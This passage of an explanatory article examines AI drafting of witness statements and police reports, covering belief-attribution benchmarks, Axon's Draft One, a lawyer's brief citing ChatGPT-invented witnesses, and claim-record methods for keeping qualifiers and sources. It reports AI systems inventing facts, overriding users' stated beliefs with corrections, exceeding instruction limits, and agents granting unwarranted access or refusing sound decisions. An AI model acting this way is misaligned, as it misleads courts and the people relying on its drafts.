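The 15 models in the 2024 preprint averaged 80.7% on third-person beliefs but 54.4% on first-person ones. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs and 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs and 14.4% of the false ones.

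Newer models' accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false third-person beliefs than for true ones, compared with a 15.5% drop for older models, according to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025). Newer models were still 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models were 95% accurate on false third-person beliefs and 62.6% accurate on false first-person beliefs. "Newer" here means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models, so even this group is now fairly old.

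The models often corrected the user instead of confirming the belief. One plausible reason for the difference between "I" and "Mary" is that developers train chat models to help the person they are talking to, which includes correcting that person's mistakes, and Mary isn't in the conversation. If this is the cause, a model might handle a lawyer's note that "the witness believes X" better than a transcript in which the witness says "I believe X". KaBLE doesn't test that, because its questions don't ask the model to draft anything.

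### When a mistaken belief is the evidence

Correcting a user's mistake is usually helpful in a chat, but in a sworn statement the mistake may be what the court needs to know. Suppose the supervisor had said, "I believed the brakes had been repaired, so I let the forklift go out." Even if nobody had repaired them, that false belief is the supervisor's entire explanation. A model that has the maintenance log could change the sentence to "The brakes had not been repaired, but I let the forklift go out." The edit corrects the repair history but makes an honest mistake look like recklessness.

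Corrections can also conceal a conflict in the evidence. If the supervisor remembers ten past four and a door log says 4.25, the judge should see both. Changing the supervisor's time to 4.25 without noting the change hides the conflict and makes the supervisor appear to corroborate the log.

KaBLE's statements are general facts that a model can learn in training, unlike whether someone repaired a particular forklift. A drafting tool that "corrected" a witness would mostly rely on other documents in the case file or its general estimate of what is likely. Asking a model only to rewrite a statement may also prompt fewer corrections than asking it a direct question, since Belem and colleagues found little link between a model's support for a claim and how it rewrote the claim. KaBLE therefore identifies a hazard for drafting but does not show how often it would occur.

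A model could answer every KaBLE question correctly and still write S1 and S4 as if the supervisor had seen both events. In KaBLE, as in ordinary English, people can believe something false but can't know it. In the law of evidence, personal knowledge depends on perception instead. S1 and S4 may both be true, and the supervisor may believe both, but only S1 is first-hand.

### The wording of the belief changes the result

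Witnesses usually use other phrases besides "I believe". Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test with 18 expressions, including "I vaguely remember", "I was told" and "I read online". They tested each of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 500 true and 500 false statements per expression.

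With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements. So a model can misreport both a hesitant witness and an emphatic one. Among the five largest models, stating 80% confidence did little harm to accuracy, but stating 100% confidence cut accuracy on false statements by 18% to 48%.

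The result for "vaguely remember" may partly reflect the meaning of the verb. Many English speakers would say that nobody can remember an event that never happened, however vivid it seems. A model that answers "no" to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" when X is false might be applying that rule. The rule would still be wrong for a sworn statement, where "I remember" reports what the witness believes they remember and the court decides whether it happened.

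Nguyen and Salim call the underlying problem task confusion, meaning that the model answers whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. In one case, the user "supposed" that a pope had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B explained that the rulers were Muslim and answered no. Another model sorted 9,000 written explanations by type and classified 42.9% as checking the facts. On false statements, models were right 25.1% of the time when they checked the facts and 75.8% of the time when they did not.

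The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt. The table shows average accuracy on false statements.

| Expression | No instruction | "Must check facts" | "Not fact checking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

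One sentence made a large difference, which suggests that the models can do the task but often attempt a different one. It is also a reason to be careful with prompts such as "make sure the statement is accurate", because the model may check the witness's account against the facts when the drafter meant that the statement should match the interview.

Models differed widely around these averages. Without extra instructions, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%. When told not to check facts, the same Qwen model confirmed 96%. Nguyen and Salim did not test the closed models sold by the largest companies. Every question was also a single exchange in which the right answer repeated the user's own words. An interview contains dozens of beliefs, some of which the witness later revises, and a drafting model has to track them without being asked about each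 one.

### Crediting the right speaker

A model also has to identify who said what. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested this on 27 publicly released recordings from British police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. Four systems transcribed the speech and labelled each utterance as coming from an officer, a member of the public or somebody else.

The best system got only 5.7% of the words wrong, but it attributed 27.7% of the utterances to the wrong side of the conversation or to neither. For the worst system, that figure was 47.6%. The systems also listed events, such as an arrest or the use of a Taser, and between 13.6% and 29.5% of those events lacked adequate support in the recording. A language model judged whether the support was adequate, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sample events.

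Most of these recordings came from news outlets and showed serious incidents, some with shouting crowds, and the researchers call the set a stress test. An interview between two people in a quiet office should produce far fewer errors. But the systems only had to choose between broad roles. A statement has to distinguish Dana from the driver, even though both are "somebody else" to the supervisor.

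Even perfect speaker labels would not solve the problem in S4. If an officer says on camera, "Your neighbour says you threatened her", a correct label attributes the words to the officer, although the allegation comes from the neighbour. A report drafted from that correctly labelled transcript could still say "He threatened his neighbour". Mustafa and Husain measured who was speaking, but not whether a system kept track of the people a speaker quoted.

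Asking a model to identify hearsay would be a different test. Whether S4 is hearsay depends on why a party offers it, so nobody can classify the sentence from its words alone. A drafting tool has to keep "Dana told me afterwards" so that lawyers can argue about admissibility later, but it doesn't have to decide whether the sentence is hearsay. The most useful test for affidavits would mix first-hand, second-hand and inferred claims in one interview, then check whether a reader of the draft could tell them apart.

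### How Draft One writes a police report

Police departments already use software that writes in this way about real events. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, turns a recording into a draft account of what one officer did and observed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group that opposes such tools, pieced together how it works from public records and Axon's manuals. *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast by the research institute RTI International, describes the general design of these products.

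1. The officer's camera records an encounter, and software converts the audio to text. Draft One doesn't use the video.
2. A variant of ChatGPT receives the text along with the vendor's own background instructions, which the officer doesn't see.
3. The model writes a narrative and inserts placeholders in square brackets where the officer may want to add something.
4. The officer fills in or deletes the placeholders, corrects the text and signs an acknowledgement that the report is consistent with their recollection.
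5. The officer copies the report into the department's records system. When the officer closes the window, the draft disappears.

This process starts from weak evidence of what happened, because a microphone mostly picks up what people say about events, including claims by suspects, neighbours and other officers. EFF notes that a deputy police chief in Anchorage, whose department tried Draft One, told reporters that if officers "saw something but didn't say it", the camera wouldn't record it. Only the officer can add those first-hand observations, usually at a placeholder, which an officer in a hurry can delete.

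Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and influences decisions on probable cause, detention and plea bargains. An officer who later uses the report to write a sworn warrant affidavit could copy any errors about where information came from.

EFF also gives the example of "yeah", which people often say to show that they are listening. The software might report it as agreement, or even as a confession.

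### Errors that officers and researchers found

*Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who tried Draft One after a search for suspects. The draft included another officer's mention of a car's colour, which the sergeant didn't remember hearing. An officer who signs such a draft as consistent with his recollection is vouching for something he doesn't recall, even though the detail may well be correct and a reviewer would probably welcome it. A careful report would say that the other officer mentioned the colour on the recording.

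In Heber City, Utah, AI software drafting a police report wrote that an officer had turned into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The officer caught the error before submitting the report, as Sims explains in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog*. Dialogue from a crime drama could produce a much more plausible error.

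An Australian officer found a more serious error while testing Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she said there were "no threats or anything like that". Adding "she said" would not have corrected the sentence, because she had said the opposite. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes the case, which ABC News in Australia first reported.

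In tests of three other kinds of AI drafting at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025, researchers told the software that an assault victim was not taken to a medical facility, without giving a reason. The software wrote that the victim had refused to go, a plausible explanation that was not in the information it was given. The Federation of American Scientists' article *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, which reports these tests, also describes an experiment in which experienced officers corrected reports containing planted errors. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a university exercise, so they may have been less careful than usual.

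These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often, because news stories would not have covered accurate drafts. Officers caught several of the errors before they did any harm.

### What the studies of police reports measured

The independent experiments on Draft One mostly tested speed and overall quality. In a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers, Adams, Barter and colleagues (*No man's hand*, 2024) found that AI assistance did not make report writing faster. Adams told the RTI podcast that about half of the officers nevertheless said it had saved them time. Officers' impressions are therefore a poor guide to the tool's speed, and possibly to its accuracy.

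In a later experiment, 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports from a trial without being told which involved AI. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, 20 of them were Draft One reports. The Draft One reports scored lower for accuracy, and Adams told the ACLU that the effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Overall quality did not differ reliably.

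The result for accuracy is suggestive but not strong. Its p-value was 0.038, and the researchers tested six dimensions of quality. If the six were independent and AI made no difference to any of them, there would still be about a 21% chance of at least one p-value that low. All six estimates were worse for the AI reports, which adds some support, although one person's ratings of the same report are hardly independent. The ratings also measured how accurate a report seemed to experienced readers, not whether each sentence matched the recording.

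The supervisors' decisions are more worrying for anyone relying on a second reader. They couldn't tell AI-assisted reports from the others, and they approved about 22% of both kinds. Adams et al. point out that supervisors approved AI-assisted reports despite rating them as less complete. The lower ratings make sense because the tool can't use anything that wasn't said aloud.

Axon's own study was more favourable. Axon's *Draft One* overview reports that 24 experts, who didn't know which reports were which, rated its narratives significantly better for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. This contradicts the supervisors less than it might seem to, because language models are good at terminology and coherence. A coherent report can still present a neighbour's allegation as something the officer saw. None of these ratings measured how many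 second-hand claims kept their source.

Axon's Draft One doesn't keep its first draft, so if "she told me" is missing, nobody can tell from the finished report whether the software left it out or the officer deleted it. According to EFF, an Axon manager told a roundtable that the first draft isn't kept "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Axon has since pointed to a default disclaimer, exportable usage reports and an audit trail that records each use of the tool, as quoted in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. Those features can show that an officer used Draft One, but not which words came from it. California now requires agencies to keep the first draft.

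### When the officer remembers the report

A draft that misstates how a witness learned something can change how the witness remembers learning it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors significantly impaired their memory of the incident. Watching for mistakes, or viewing the body-camera footage, largely prevented this.

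The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there should have a stronger memory to compare with the draft. Even so, the experiment supports the fear that readers can mistake what a document says for their own memory. Readers who make this mistake may sincerely answer yes when asked "Do you remember this?" about a false detail before they sign.

An officer who writes a report unaided has a chance to sort out sources along the way. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, told the RTI podcast that writing made investigators take stock of what they knew and where it came from. He would ask himself whether he believed something only because "a single informant with an agenda" had told him. An officer who edits a finished narrative has less reason to ask that, because the text already reads as established fact.

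### The invented witnesses in New Mexico

In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court sanctioned lawyer Stephen Aarons over testimony that had no source, in a brief appealing a client's murder conviction. Aarons told the court he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary". The justices found that the brief "contained false testimony from wholly fabricated witnesses". It included made-up police testimony and statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt. The court fined Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt for failing to verify the filing and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. He called it an honest mistake and said he hadn't understood how far AI could invent facts, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters report.

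The document was an appeal brief, in which a lawyer sets out legal arguments and describes the trial evidence, not a sworn statement signed by a witness. A declarant reading a draft of their own evidence would be more likely to notice an event that never happened, although the officers who missed the planted knife show that reading isn't always enough.

The case is an extreme example of losing provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from. When a draft leaves out Dana, the lawyer can find her by going back to the interview, but in this case there was nobody to find. That also made the error easier to expose, because anyone who checked a reliable trial transcript would have seen that the witnesses never testified. A similar check against the interview would miss the error in the faulty version of S4, because every word of "the brakes had been reported the week before" is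 in the interview.

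## Drafting methods that carry each qualifier and source into the final text

A later check against the interview can miss the loss of Dana's name, so a drafting system should protect it before anyone writes the sentence. The system can store each claim with the declarant's own qualifier and source of belief, then build the statement from those entries. Researchers have tested several parts of this proposed process, mostly on news reports, chatbot answers and contracts, but no published test seems to cover the whole process or to use witness statements.

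### From transcript to signed sentence

1. Split the transcript into single claims, keeping each qualifier with every claim it covers.
2. Store a claim record for each one, with the declarant's exact words, the qualifier, the source of belief and the place in the transcript.
3. Ask the declarant about any record whose source or confidence is unclear, and add the dated answer.
4. Choose the form the court allows for that kind of claim, or leave the claim out.
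5. Write the sentence from the record.
6. Keep a link from the sentence to its record, and so to the passage in the transcript.

Splitting a statement into records needs care because it can separate a claim from its basis or its qualifier. In S5, the supervisor saw the driver looking down and inferred that he was on his phone. The record about the phone has to point to the record about looking down, or a later editor can keep the conclusion and drop the observation. In S2, "I'm not good with speeds" qualifies both "fast" and "ten miles an hour", so it belongs in both records. A program that cut the transcript at every comma would store that qualifier as a separate fact about the supervisor, and a drafter would probably discard it as irrelevant.

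The records should contain no court-specific wording, so that an English interim statement and an American declaration can draw on the same records, with only the choice of form in step 4 differing. If the supervisor later corrects a sentence, the system should add a new dated entry and keep the old one, because the first wording also has evidential value.

### What FactBank records about a claim

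Linguists have worked on a similar problem for years. *From structure to interpretation*, by Saurí and Pustejovsky, describes FactBank, a collection of 208 news documents in which annotators coded 8,837 events by how certain each one is according to a particular source. The codes record whether the source presents the event as certain, probable or possible, and as happening or not happening. Another code covers sources who don't know or don't commit themselves. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2009), in *FactBank 1.0 Corpus documentation*, call factuality "a matter of perspective", since different people may view the same event differently.

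The scheme would code the supervisor's lines roughly like this:

| Claim | According to | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The forklift came round the end of the aisle (S1) | The supervisor | Certain |
| It was going ten miles an hour (S2) | The supervisor | Possible |
| Somebody had reported the brakes (S4) | The supervisor | Uncommitted |
| Somebody had reported the brakes (S4) | Dana, according to the supervisor | Certain |
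| The driver was on his phone (S5) | The supervisor | Probable |
| The alarm sounded (S6) | The supervisor | Uncommitted |

S4 has two rows because two people have a view on it. The supervisor seems to trust Dana, but saying "Dana told me" commits the supervisor only to the conversation having happened. Ontario's rule for motions addresses this by requiring declarants to state that they believe the information. A drafter has to ask the supervisor whether they believe Dana rather than guess.

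*FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) has annotators test a sentence's degree of certainty by adding an opposite claim. "I saw the forklift come round the end of the aisle, but possibly it didn't" contradicts itself, so S1 is certain. S5 is probable, because a speaker can say "I think the driver was on his phone, but possibly he wasn't" but not "I think he was, but he probably wasn't." "Maybe" is weaker, because a speaker can say "Maybe it was ten miles an hour, but it probably wasn't" without contradiction.

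In the guidelines, Saurí codes "John does not know whether Mary came" as leaving her arrival open, but in "John does not know that Mary came", the writer treats her arrival as a fact. Changing one word in S6 to make it "I don't remember that the alarm sounded" would similarly suggest that the alarm did sound.

Trained annotators using these tests agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 for identifying sources and 0.82 for coding certainty, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Belem's online annotators reached only about 0.25 on a comparable scale when they judged which of two texts sounded more certain. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a drafter will probably get more consistent answers from a specific test than from asking how certain a sentence sounds.

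About two thirds of the coding disagreements that Saurí and Pustejovsky analysed came from real ambiguity in the text. Often the annotators couldn't tell how much of a sentence a reporting phrase covered. A witness who says "He came round too fast and the brakes were gone, Dana said" creates the same difficulty, since Dana may have said all of it or only the part about the brakes.

FactBank's codes are too coarse to serve as the claim record. They mark the supervisor as "uncommitted" in both S4 and S6, although the supervisor passes on a report in one and describes a gap in memory in the other. The codes apply to events, so they can't record the "about" in "about ten past four". They also don't show whether a speaker who is certain of an event saw it or read about it. The scheme works outside newspapers to some extent. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary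 Proceedings* (2025) applies FactBank's category of verbs that introduce a new source, such as "say" and "know", to parliamentary debate.

### "Dana told me that the mechanic thought..."

Suppose the supervisor had added, "Dana told me that the mechanic thought the brake pads were worn." This claim comes through three people. FactBank records them as a chain of sources, which starts with the mechanic, whose view it is, and works back through Dana to the supervisor.

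| Whose view of the brake pads | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor | Uncommitted | The supervisor only repeats Dana |
| Dana, according to the supervisor | Uncommitted | Dana only repeats the mechanic |
| The mechanic, according to the supervisor | Uncommitted | The supervisor never heard the mechanic's opinion directly |
| The mechanic, according to Dana, according to the supervisor | Certain | "Thought" reports what the mechanic believed |

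Only the full sentence, "Dana told me that the mechanic thought the brake pads were worn", shows both who held the view and how the supervisor learned of it. If a draft omits Dana and reads "The mechanic thought the brake pads were worn", the supervisor appears to know the mechanic's opinion first-hand. If it omits the mechanic and reads "Dana told me that the brake pads were worn", Dana appears to vouch for a fault she may never have seen.

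The "certain" code in the last row is debatable. Saurí codes "I think" as probable, but she codes the experts as certain in her example "Many experts thought it would not be modified soon". The mechanic may have told Dana flatly that the pads were worn, or may have said "I think they're worn". The word "thought" fits both, so the record should keep it and leave the mechanic's confidence blank.

An English interim statement could read: "Dana Reid told me after the accident that the mechanic, whose name I do not know, thought the brake pads were worn." In a US federal court, a party offering this to prove the condition of the pads would have to show that the hearsay rule bars neither Dana's remark nor the mechanic's, so it would do better to find the mechanic.

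Language models have been poor at extracting such chains. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) gave seven models FactBank sentences and asked for each event, its source and its code. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of correct entries a model found with the share of its entries that were correct. The best scores were 78.9% for the writer's own beliefs and 25.3% for beliefs attributed to other people. Of the 326 errors they examined in the best system's answers on attributed beliefs, the largest group (123) had the wrong source, often because the model credited the writer, just as a draft might credit the supervisor with Dana's information.

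The test was strict, because an entry counted only if the event, the source and the code were all correct, and FactBank has unusual conventions about what counts as an event. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better. Until somebody repeats the test on interviews, a person should confirm every source a model extracts.

### Why the record keeps the witness's words

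A system could store S5 in a form that would be easy to search, such as "driver on phone, confidence: probable", and keep the supervisor's words as well. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gives some reasons to keep them. He studied memory products, which store facts from conversations for an AI agent to use later. Two of these products always turned a casual remark about a user called Alice being promoted into a flat record that she was an administrator. A system that stored each remark verbatim never made that change.

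Labelling the flat record "unverified" only partly helped. Agents using the labelled records still gave Alice access she shouldn't have had in about 37% of requests, compared with 17% when the system had stored the original remark with the same label. Storing the remark verbatim without the label was not enough either, because four of the five models ignored its tentative wording and acted on it as if it were established. These were artificial tests by a single researcher, and deciding who may use a computer system is very different from drafting a statement. Still, the results suggest that a drafting model may ignore a separate confidence label, so the software should put the qualifier in the sentence itself.

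Kwon also tried a memory product that stores facts as a network of relationships. It handled "probably an admin" properly for all 12 test subjects but removed the attribution from all 12 attributed claims. A system that keeps "I think" could still lose "Dana told me", so the claim record has separate fields for qualifier and source.

Earlier annotation schemes provide most of the other fields. *Provenance for Linguistic Corpora Through Nanopublications* (2020) describes PARC, a corpus that divides each attribution into a source, the content and a cue (the words that connect them). In S4, the source is Dana and the cue is "told me". *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) describes De Facto, a program whose profile of an event includes when the source assessed it. That field would preserve "afterwards" in S4. *OmniToM* (2026), a test of how models reason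 about story characters' beliefs, has a label for how each character acquired a belief. FactBank's codes have no such label.

A record also needs to show which entries derive from others. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proposes a sequence of records in which a summary inherits the evidence behind the passage it summarises and doesn't count as a second observation. If Dana's remark appears in the transcript, a case summary and an earlier draft, the system should trace all three to one conversation. Otherwise a model that reads the whole file might mistake the repetition for corroboration. The scheme is an abstract specification, and nobody has deployed it.

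### Asking without leading

The interviewer needs to ask a follow-up question only when the answer could change the source, the legal form or the wording of a disputed fact. Asking about all nine records in the supervisor's account would be tedious, and a witness who has to defend every sentence may start expressing doubts they don't have.

These questions are suggestions and do not come from a tested protocol.

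| What is unclear | Neutral question | Leading question to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| How the supervisor knew the time | "How did you arrive at that time?" | "Did you look at the clock?" |
| What lies behind "I think" in S5 | "What did you see the driver doing?" | "So you saw his phone?" |
| What Dana knew | "What, if anything, did Dana say about how she knew?" | "Dana had seen the report, hadn't she?" |
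| What the supervisor heard | "What, if anything, do you remember hearing?" | "So there was no alarm?" |
| Who was driving | "What can you tell me about who was driving?" | "It was Marcus, wasn't it?" |

A neutral question lets the witness answer "I don't know", and the interviewer should record that answer like any other. Pressing the witness to give their certainty as a percentage would produce a number that looks more exact than the memory it is based on.

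Models can find gaps in a document. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, gave GPT-4o written requirements for a complaint about a flat, a sale contract and an employment contract, with five flawed drafts of each. The model's questions covered all the missing information in 14 of the 15 cases. Some also concerned matters outside the requirements, although its instructions prohibited this. A drafting tool for witnesses needs questions that are both complete and neutral, but the study measured only completeness.

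### Hedges that express politeness

Some uses of "I think" have little to do with doubt. Suppose the interviewer asks who was in charge of the shift and the supervisor replies, with a slight smile, "I think that was me." A system that preserves every hedge would write "I think I was in charge of the shift." This makes the supervisor appear unsure of their own job, which the other side's lawyer could easily question.

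FactBank's rules would not help here because they treat a first-person "I think" as a sign of probability, and Saurí tells annotators to judge each sentence without using the surrounding sentences. The transcript also lacks tone of voice. The interviewer can resolve the doubt by asking, "What was your role on that shift?" If the answer is "I was the supervisor", the statement can use those words, and the record can keep both answers.

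If the declarant isn't available, the system should keep the hedge and flag it, so that somebody can settle the question before the declarant signs.

Software can also add doubts that nobody expressed. Belem and colleagues found that an instruction to preserve certainty shifted the balance of errors towards weakened claims. In one of Kwon's tests, a warning not to trust a stored fact made agents refuse to decide even when the fact was correct. A more specific instruction, to keep the speaker's own stance, worked better. It cut wrong decisions on hedged remarks from 45% to 10% without weakening confident statements. Applied to S1, this means writing "I saw the forklift" with no qualifier, since the supervisor used none. Putting "to the best of my recollection" in front of all six lines would be just as misleading as deleting it from S3, because the reader could no longer tell that the time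 was the doubtful part.

### The completed records

These records cover the supervisor's six lines. The times, the follow-up answers and Dana's surname and job are invented.

| Record | Words and place in recording | Qualifier | Source of belief | Follow-up answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | "I saw the forklift come round the end of the aisle." (02:14) | None | Sight | Not needed |
| S2a | "It was going fast" (02:19) | "I'm not good with speeds" | Sight | Not needed |
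| S2b | "maybe ten miles an hour" (02:21) | "maybe"; "I'm not good with speeds" | Sight, estimated by eye | Not needed |
| S3 | "To the best of my recollection it was about ten past four." (02:30) | "To the best of my recollection"; "about" | Inference from the end of a break | "My break ends at four and I hadn't been back long." |
| S4a | "Dana told me afterwards" (02:41) | None | Heard Dana say it | "Dana Reid, from maintenance. It was the next morning." |
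| S4b | "that the brakes had been reported the week before" (02:43) | None | Dana, whose own source is unknown | "She didn't say how she knew." |
| S5a | "he was looking down" (02:55) | None | Sight | "I just saw his head down. I didn't see a phone." |
| S5b | "I think the driver was on his phone" (02:52) | "I think" | Inference from S5a | Same answer as S5a |
| S6 | "I don't remember whether the alarm sounded." (03:08) | "I don't remember whether" | None | Not needed |

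The answer about the break fills the gap S3 has had since the interview. It also changes how a drafter should treat the time, because the supervisor worked it out and didn't read it from a clock. A statement could say, "To the best of my recollection it was about 4.10 pm. My break ends at 4.00 pm and I had not been back long."

Here are the finished paragraphs for S2, S4 and S5.

| Records | English interim witness statement | US summary-judgment declaration |
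|---|---|---|
| S2a and S2b | "The forklift was going fast, maybe 10 miles an hour. I am not good with speeds." | The same |
| S4a and S4b | "The morning after the accident, Dana Reid, who works in maintenance, told me that the brakes had been reported the week before. She did not say how she knew." | The same if the hearsay rules let the party use Dana's remark. Otherwise leave it out and find whoever made or received the report. |
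| S5a and S5b | "I think the driver was on his phone, because he was looking down. I did not see a phone." | "I saw the driver looking down. I did not see a phone." |

These paragraphs are slightly longer than the smooth draft but still easy to read. Most of the edits replace "it" with "the forklift", write out contractions, or put Dana's details where a stranger needs them. The lawyer who wants to blame the driver may not welcome the sentence "I did not see a phone". Without it, though, a reader could think S5 means the supervisor saw more than a lowered head, and the other side would bring out the truth in cross-examination anyway.

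### Four ways to produce the sentences

Once the records are complete, a system can turn them into prose in several ways.

| Method | What it protects | Cost in readability | How it fails | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the witness and edit lightly | The wording of qualifiers and sources | High for a rambling interview | A quotation can lose its context | Stored remarks for AI agents |
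| Lock the qualifier phrases | The exact words of each locked phrase | Low to moderate | The phrase can end up attached to the wrong claim | Contract text that a prompt said to keep |
| Fill templates from the records | The presence of a source and qualifier | Moderate, because sentences repeat | A wrong record produces a convincing wrong sentence | Court forms, and chatbot answers with template hedges |
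| Rewrite freely and reject altered versions | Whatever the test can detect | Lowest | The test misses some changes | Scientific sentences and model-written text |

Quoting and light editing work well for S2, where the supervisor's sentence is already short and clear, but much less well for an hour of digressions. They also preserve any mistake in the transcript, and an editor can still mislead by quoting selectively, as with "The driver was on his phone," which is an exact quotation from S5.

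Drafting software can protect a qualifier such as "to the best of my recollection" by replacing it with a marker before the model sees the text, then restoring the words. Telling the model not to change the phrase is much less reliable. Lauritsen and Westermann supplied an employment contract in which the model was supposed to fill only certain blanks. Only one of the five finished contracts complied. In the others, the model changed details that should have stayed fixed, such as dates, or mishandled an optional clause. For text that must stay intact, they point to "semi-structured drafting", an approach in an earlier prototype called Dallma that can guarantee that parts of a document don't change.

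Even if the lock never fails, the model can still attach the locked qualifier to the wrong claim. For example, it could write "To the best of my recollection the forklift came round the end of the aisle. It was 4.10 pm." The qualifier now weakens the claim about the forklift (S1) and leaves the time looking exact. The lock should therefore cover the qualifier and its claim together.

Templates work well for sources. A template such as "[Name], who [role], told me [when] that [content]" leaves the sentence unfinished until somebody supplies Dana's name. Legal services have long used such software. LawHelp Interactive, a free American service, has produced more than a million document packages a year, mostly from templates. Lauritsen and Westermann consider these systems very good at court forms but poorly suited to long narratives. Witnesses in English commercial trials must also describe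 their recall in their own words, and a statement that uses the same template for every paragraph about memory may fail that requirement.

The repetition also bothers readers, at least in chatbot answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, compared their method with an earlier one that trained models on simple hedge templates. Human raters preferred the newer method's wording in 95% to 98% of comparisons, depending on whether they judged variety, naturalness, helpfulness or fit to the context.

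Their method has two stages. In the first, they train a model to give each sentence of its answer a confidence score that matches how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The training gives extra weight to good answers when the model also accurately predicts how well its scores match that consistency. In the second stage, software looks up hedges that suit each score, and another model works them into the text.

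They tested this on ten sets of questions and reasoning problems. On a scale where 1 means expressed confidence perfectly matches the model's underlying confidence, two models scored 0.84 and 0.83 when confidence was expressed in numbers, and 0.82 and 0.83 after the second stage turned those numbers into words. The scores barely changed, which supports the idea of settling confidence before writing any prose.

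Unlike a chatbot, a witness has already chosen the words. Converting the supervisor's "maybe" to 0.5 and then back into English might produce "possibly", "perhaps" or "there is an even chance that", and the last would be absurd in a statement. A drafting tool could use the same two stages without the number, giving the second model "maybe" itself as the required hedge.

Free rewriting with a rejection test reads best, because the model can rearrange anything. Its reliability depends on how often the model alters a claim and how often the test notices. Let *p* be the share of rewrites that alter certainty, *m* the share of altered rewrites that the test misses and *f* the share of faithful rewrites that it wrongly rejects. The share of accepted sentences that are altered is then

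*pm* ÷ (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Figures from Belem and colleagues allow a rough estimate. About 40% of scientific paraphrases changed in certainty even with careful instructions (*p* = 0.40). In a trial on specially built pairs, their model judge missed 9% of strengthened sentences (*m* = 0.09) and reported a difference in 13% of equal ones (*f* = 0.13). At these rates, about 6.5% of the accepted sentences, or one in 15, would still be altered. The real figure would probably be higher, because the changes in the built pairs were easier to spot than many real ones. If the system keeps rewriting until a sentence passes, it will also tend to select changes that the test misses, so after one or two failures it should use the witness's own words.

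A test for certainty would also miss claims that have no support at all. *RARR* (2022) describes a method that searches for evidence behind a model's text and revises the text to agree with that evidence, while preserving as much of the original as possible. The paper acknowledges that the method tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Some of those claims need none, but others are inventions that it should remove. In a witness statement, the transcript and the follow-up answers are the evidence, and the software should delete any factual claim that links to neither.

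Combining methods looks more promising than using any one alone. Templates can ensure that each second-hand claim includes its source, locked passages can keep "maybe" and "I think" with their claims, and a model can order the paragraphs and smooth the transitions between them. Nobody has yet compared these methods on the same interviews, so the choice depends on how each one fails.

### Tools that come close

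Lauritsen and Westermann describe a drafting assistant for people in Washington State who want a court order against domestic violence. An online form already collects names and dates, but applicants must write their story in an empty box without help. The assistant would ask questions, write a draft and show it to the applicant with the question "Does this seem accurate and complete?" They have built a quick prototype but haven't reported testing it.

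The plan shows how easily a helpful tool can conflict with the rules on witness evidence. It suggests that the assistant could use leading questions to gather material, and acknowledges that critics may call this "coaching the witness". Showing someone a finished story and asking them to approve it also resembles a practice that English commercial courts tell lawyers to avoid. An applicant with no lawyer needs help, and a blank box is a poor alternative. Open questions and visible claim records would provide that help with less risk of suggesting what the applicant should say.

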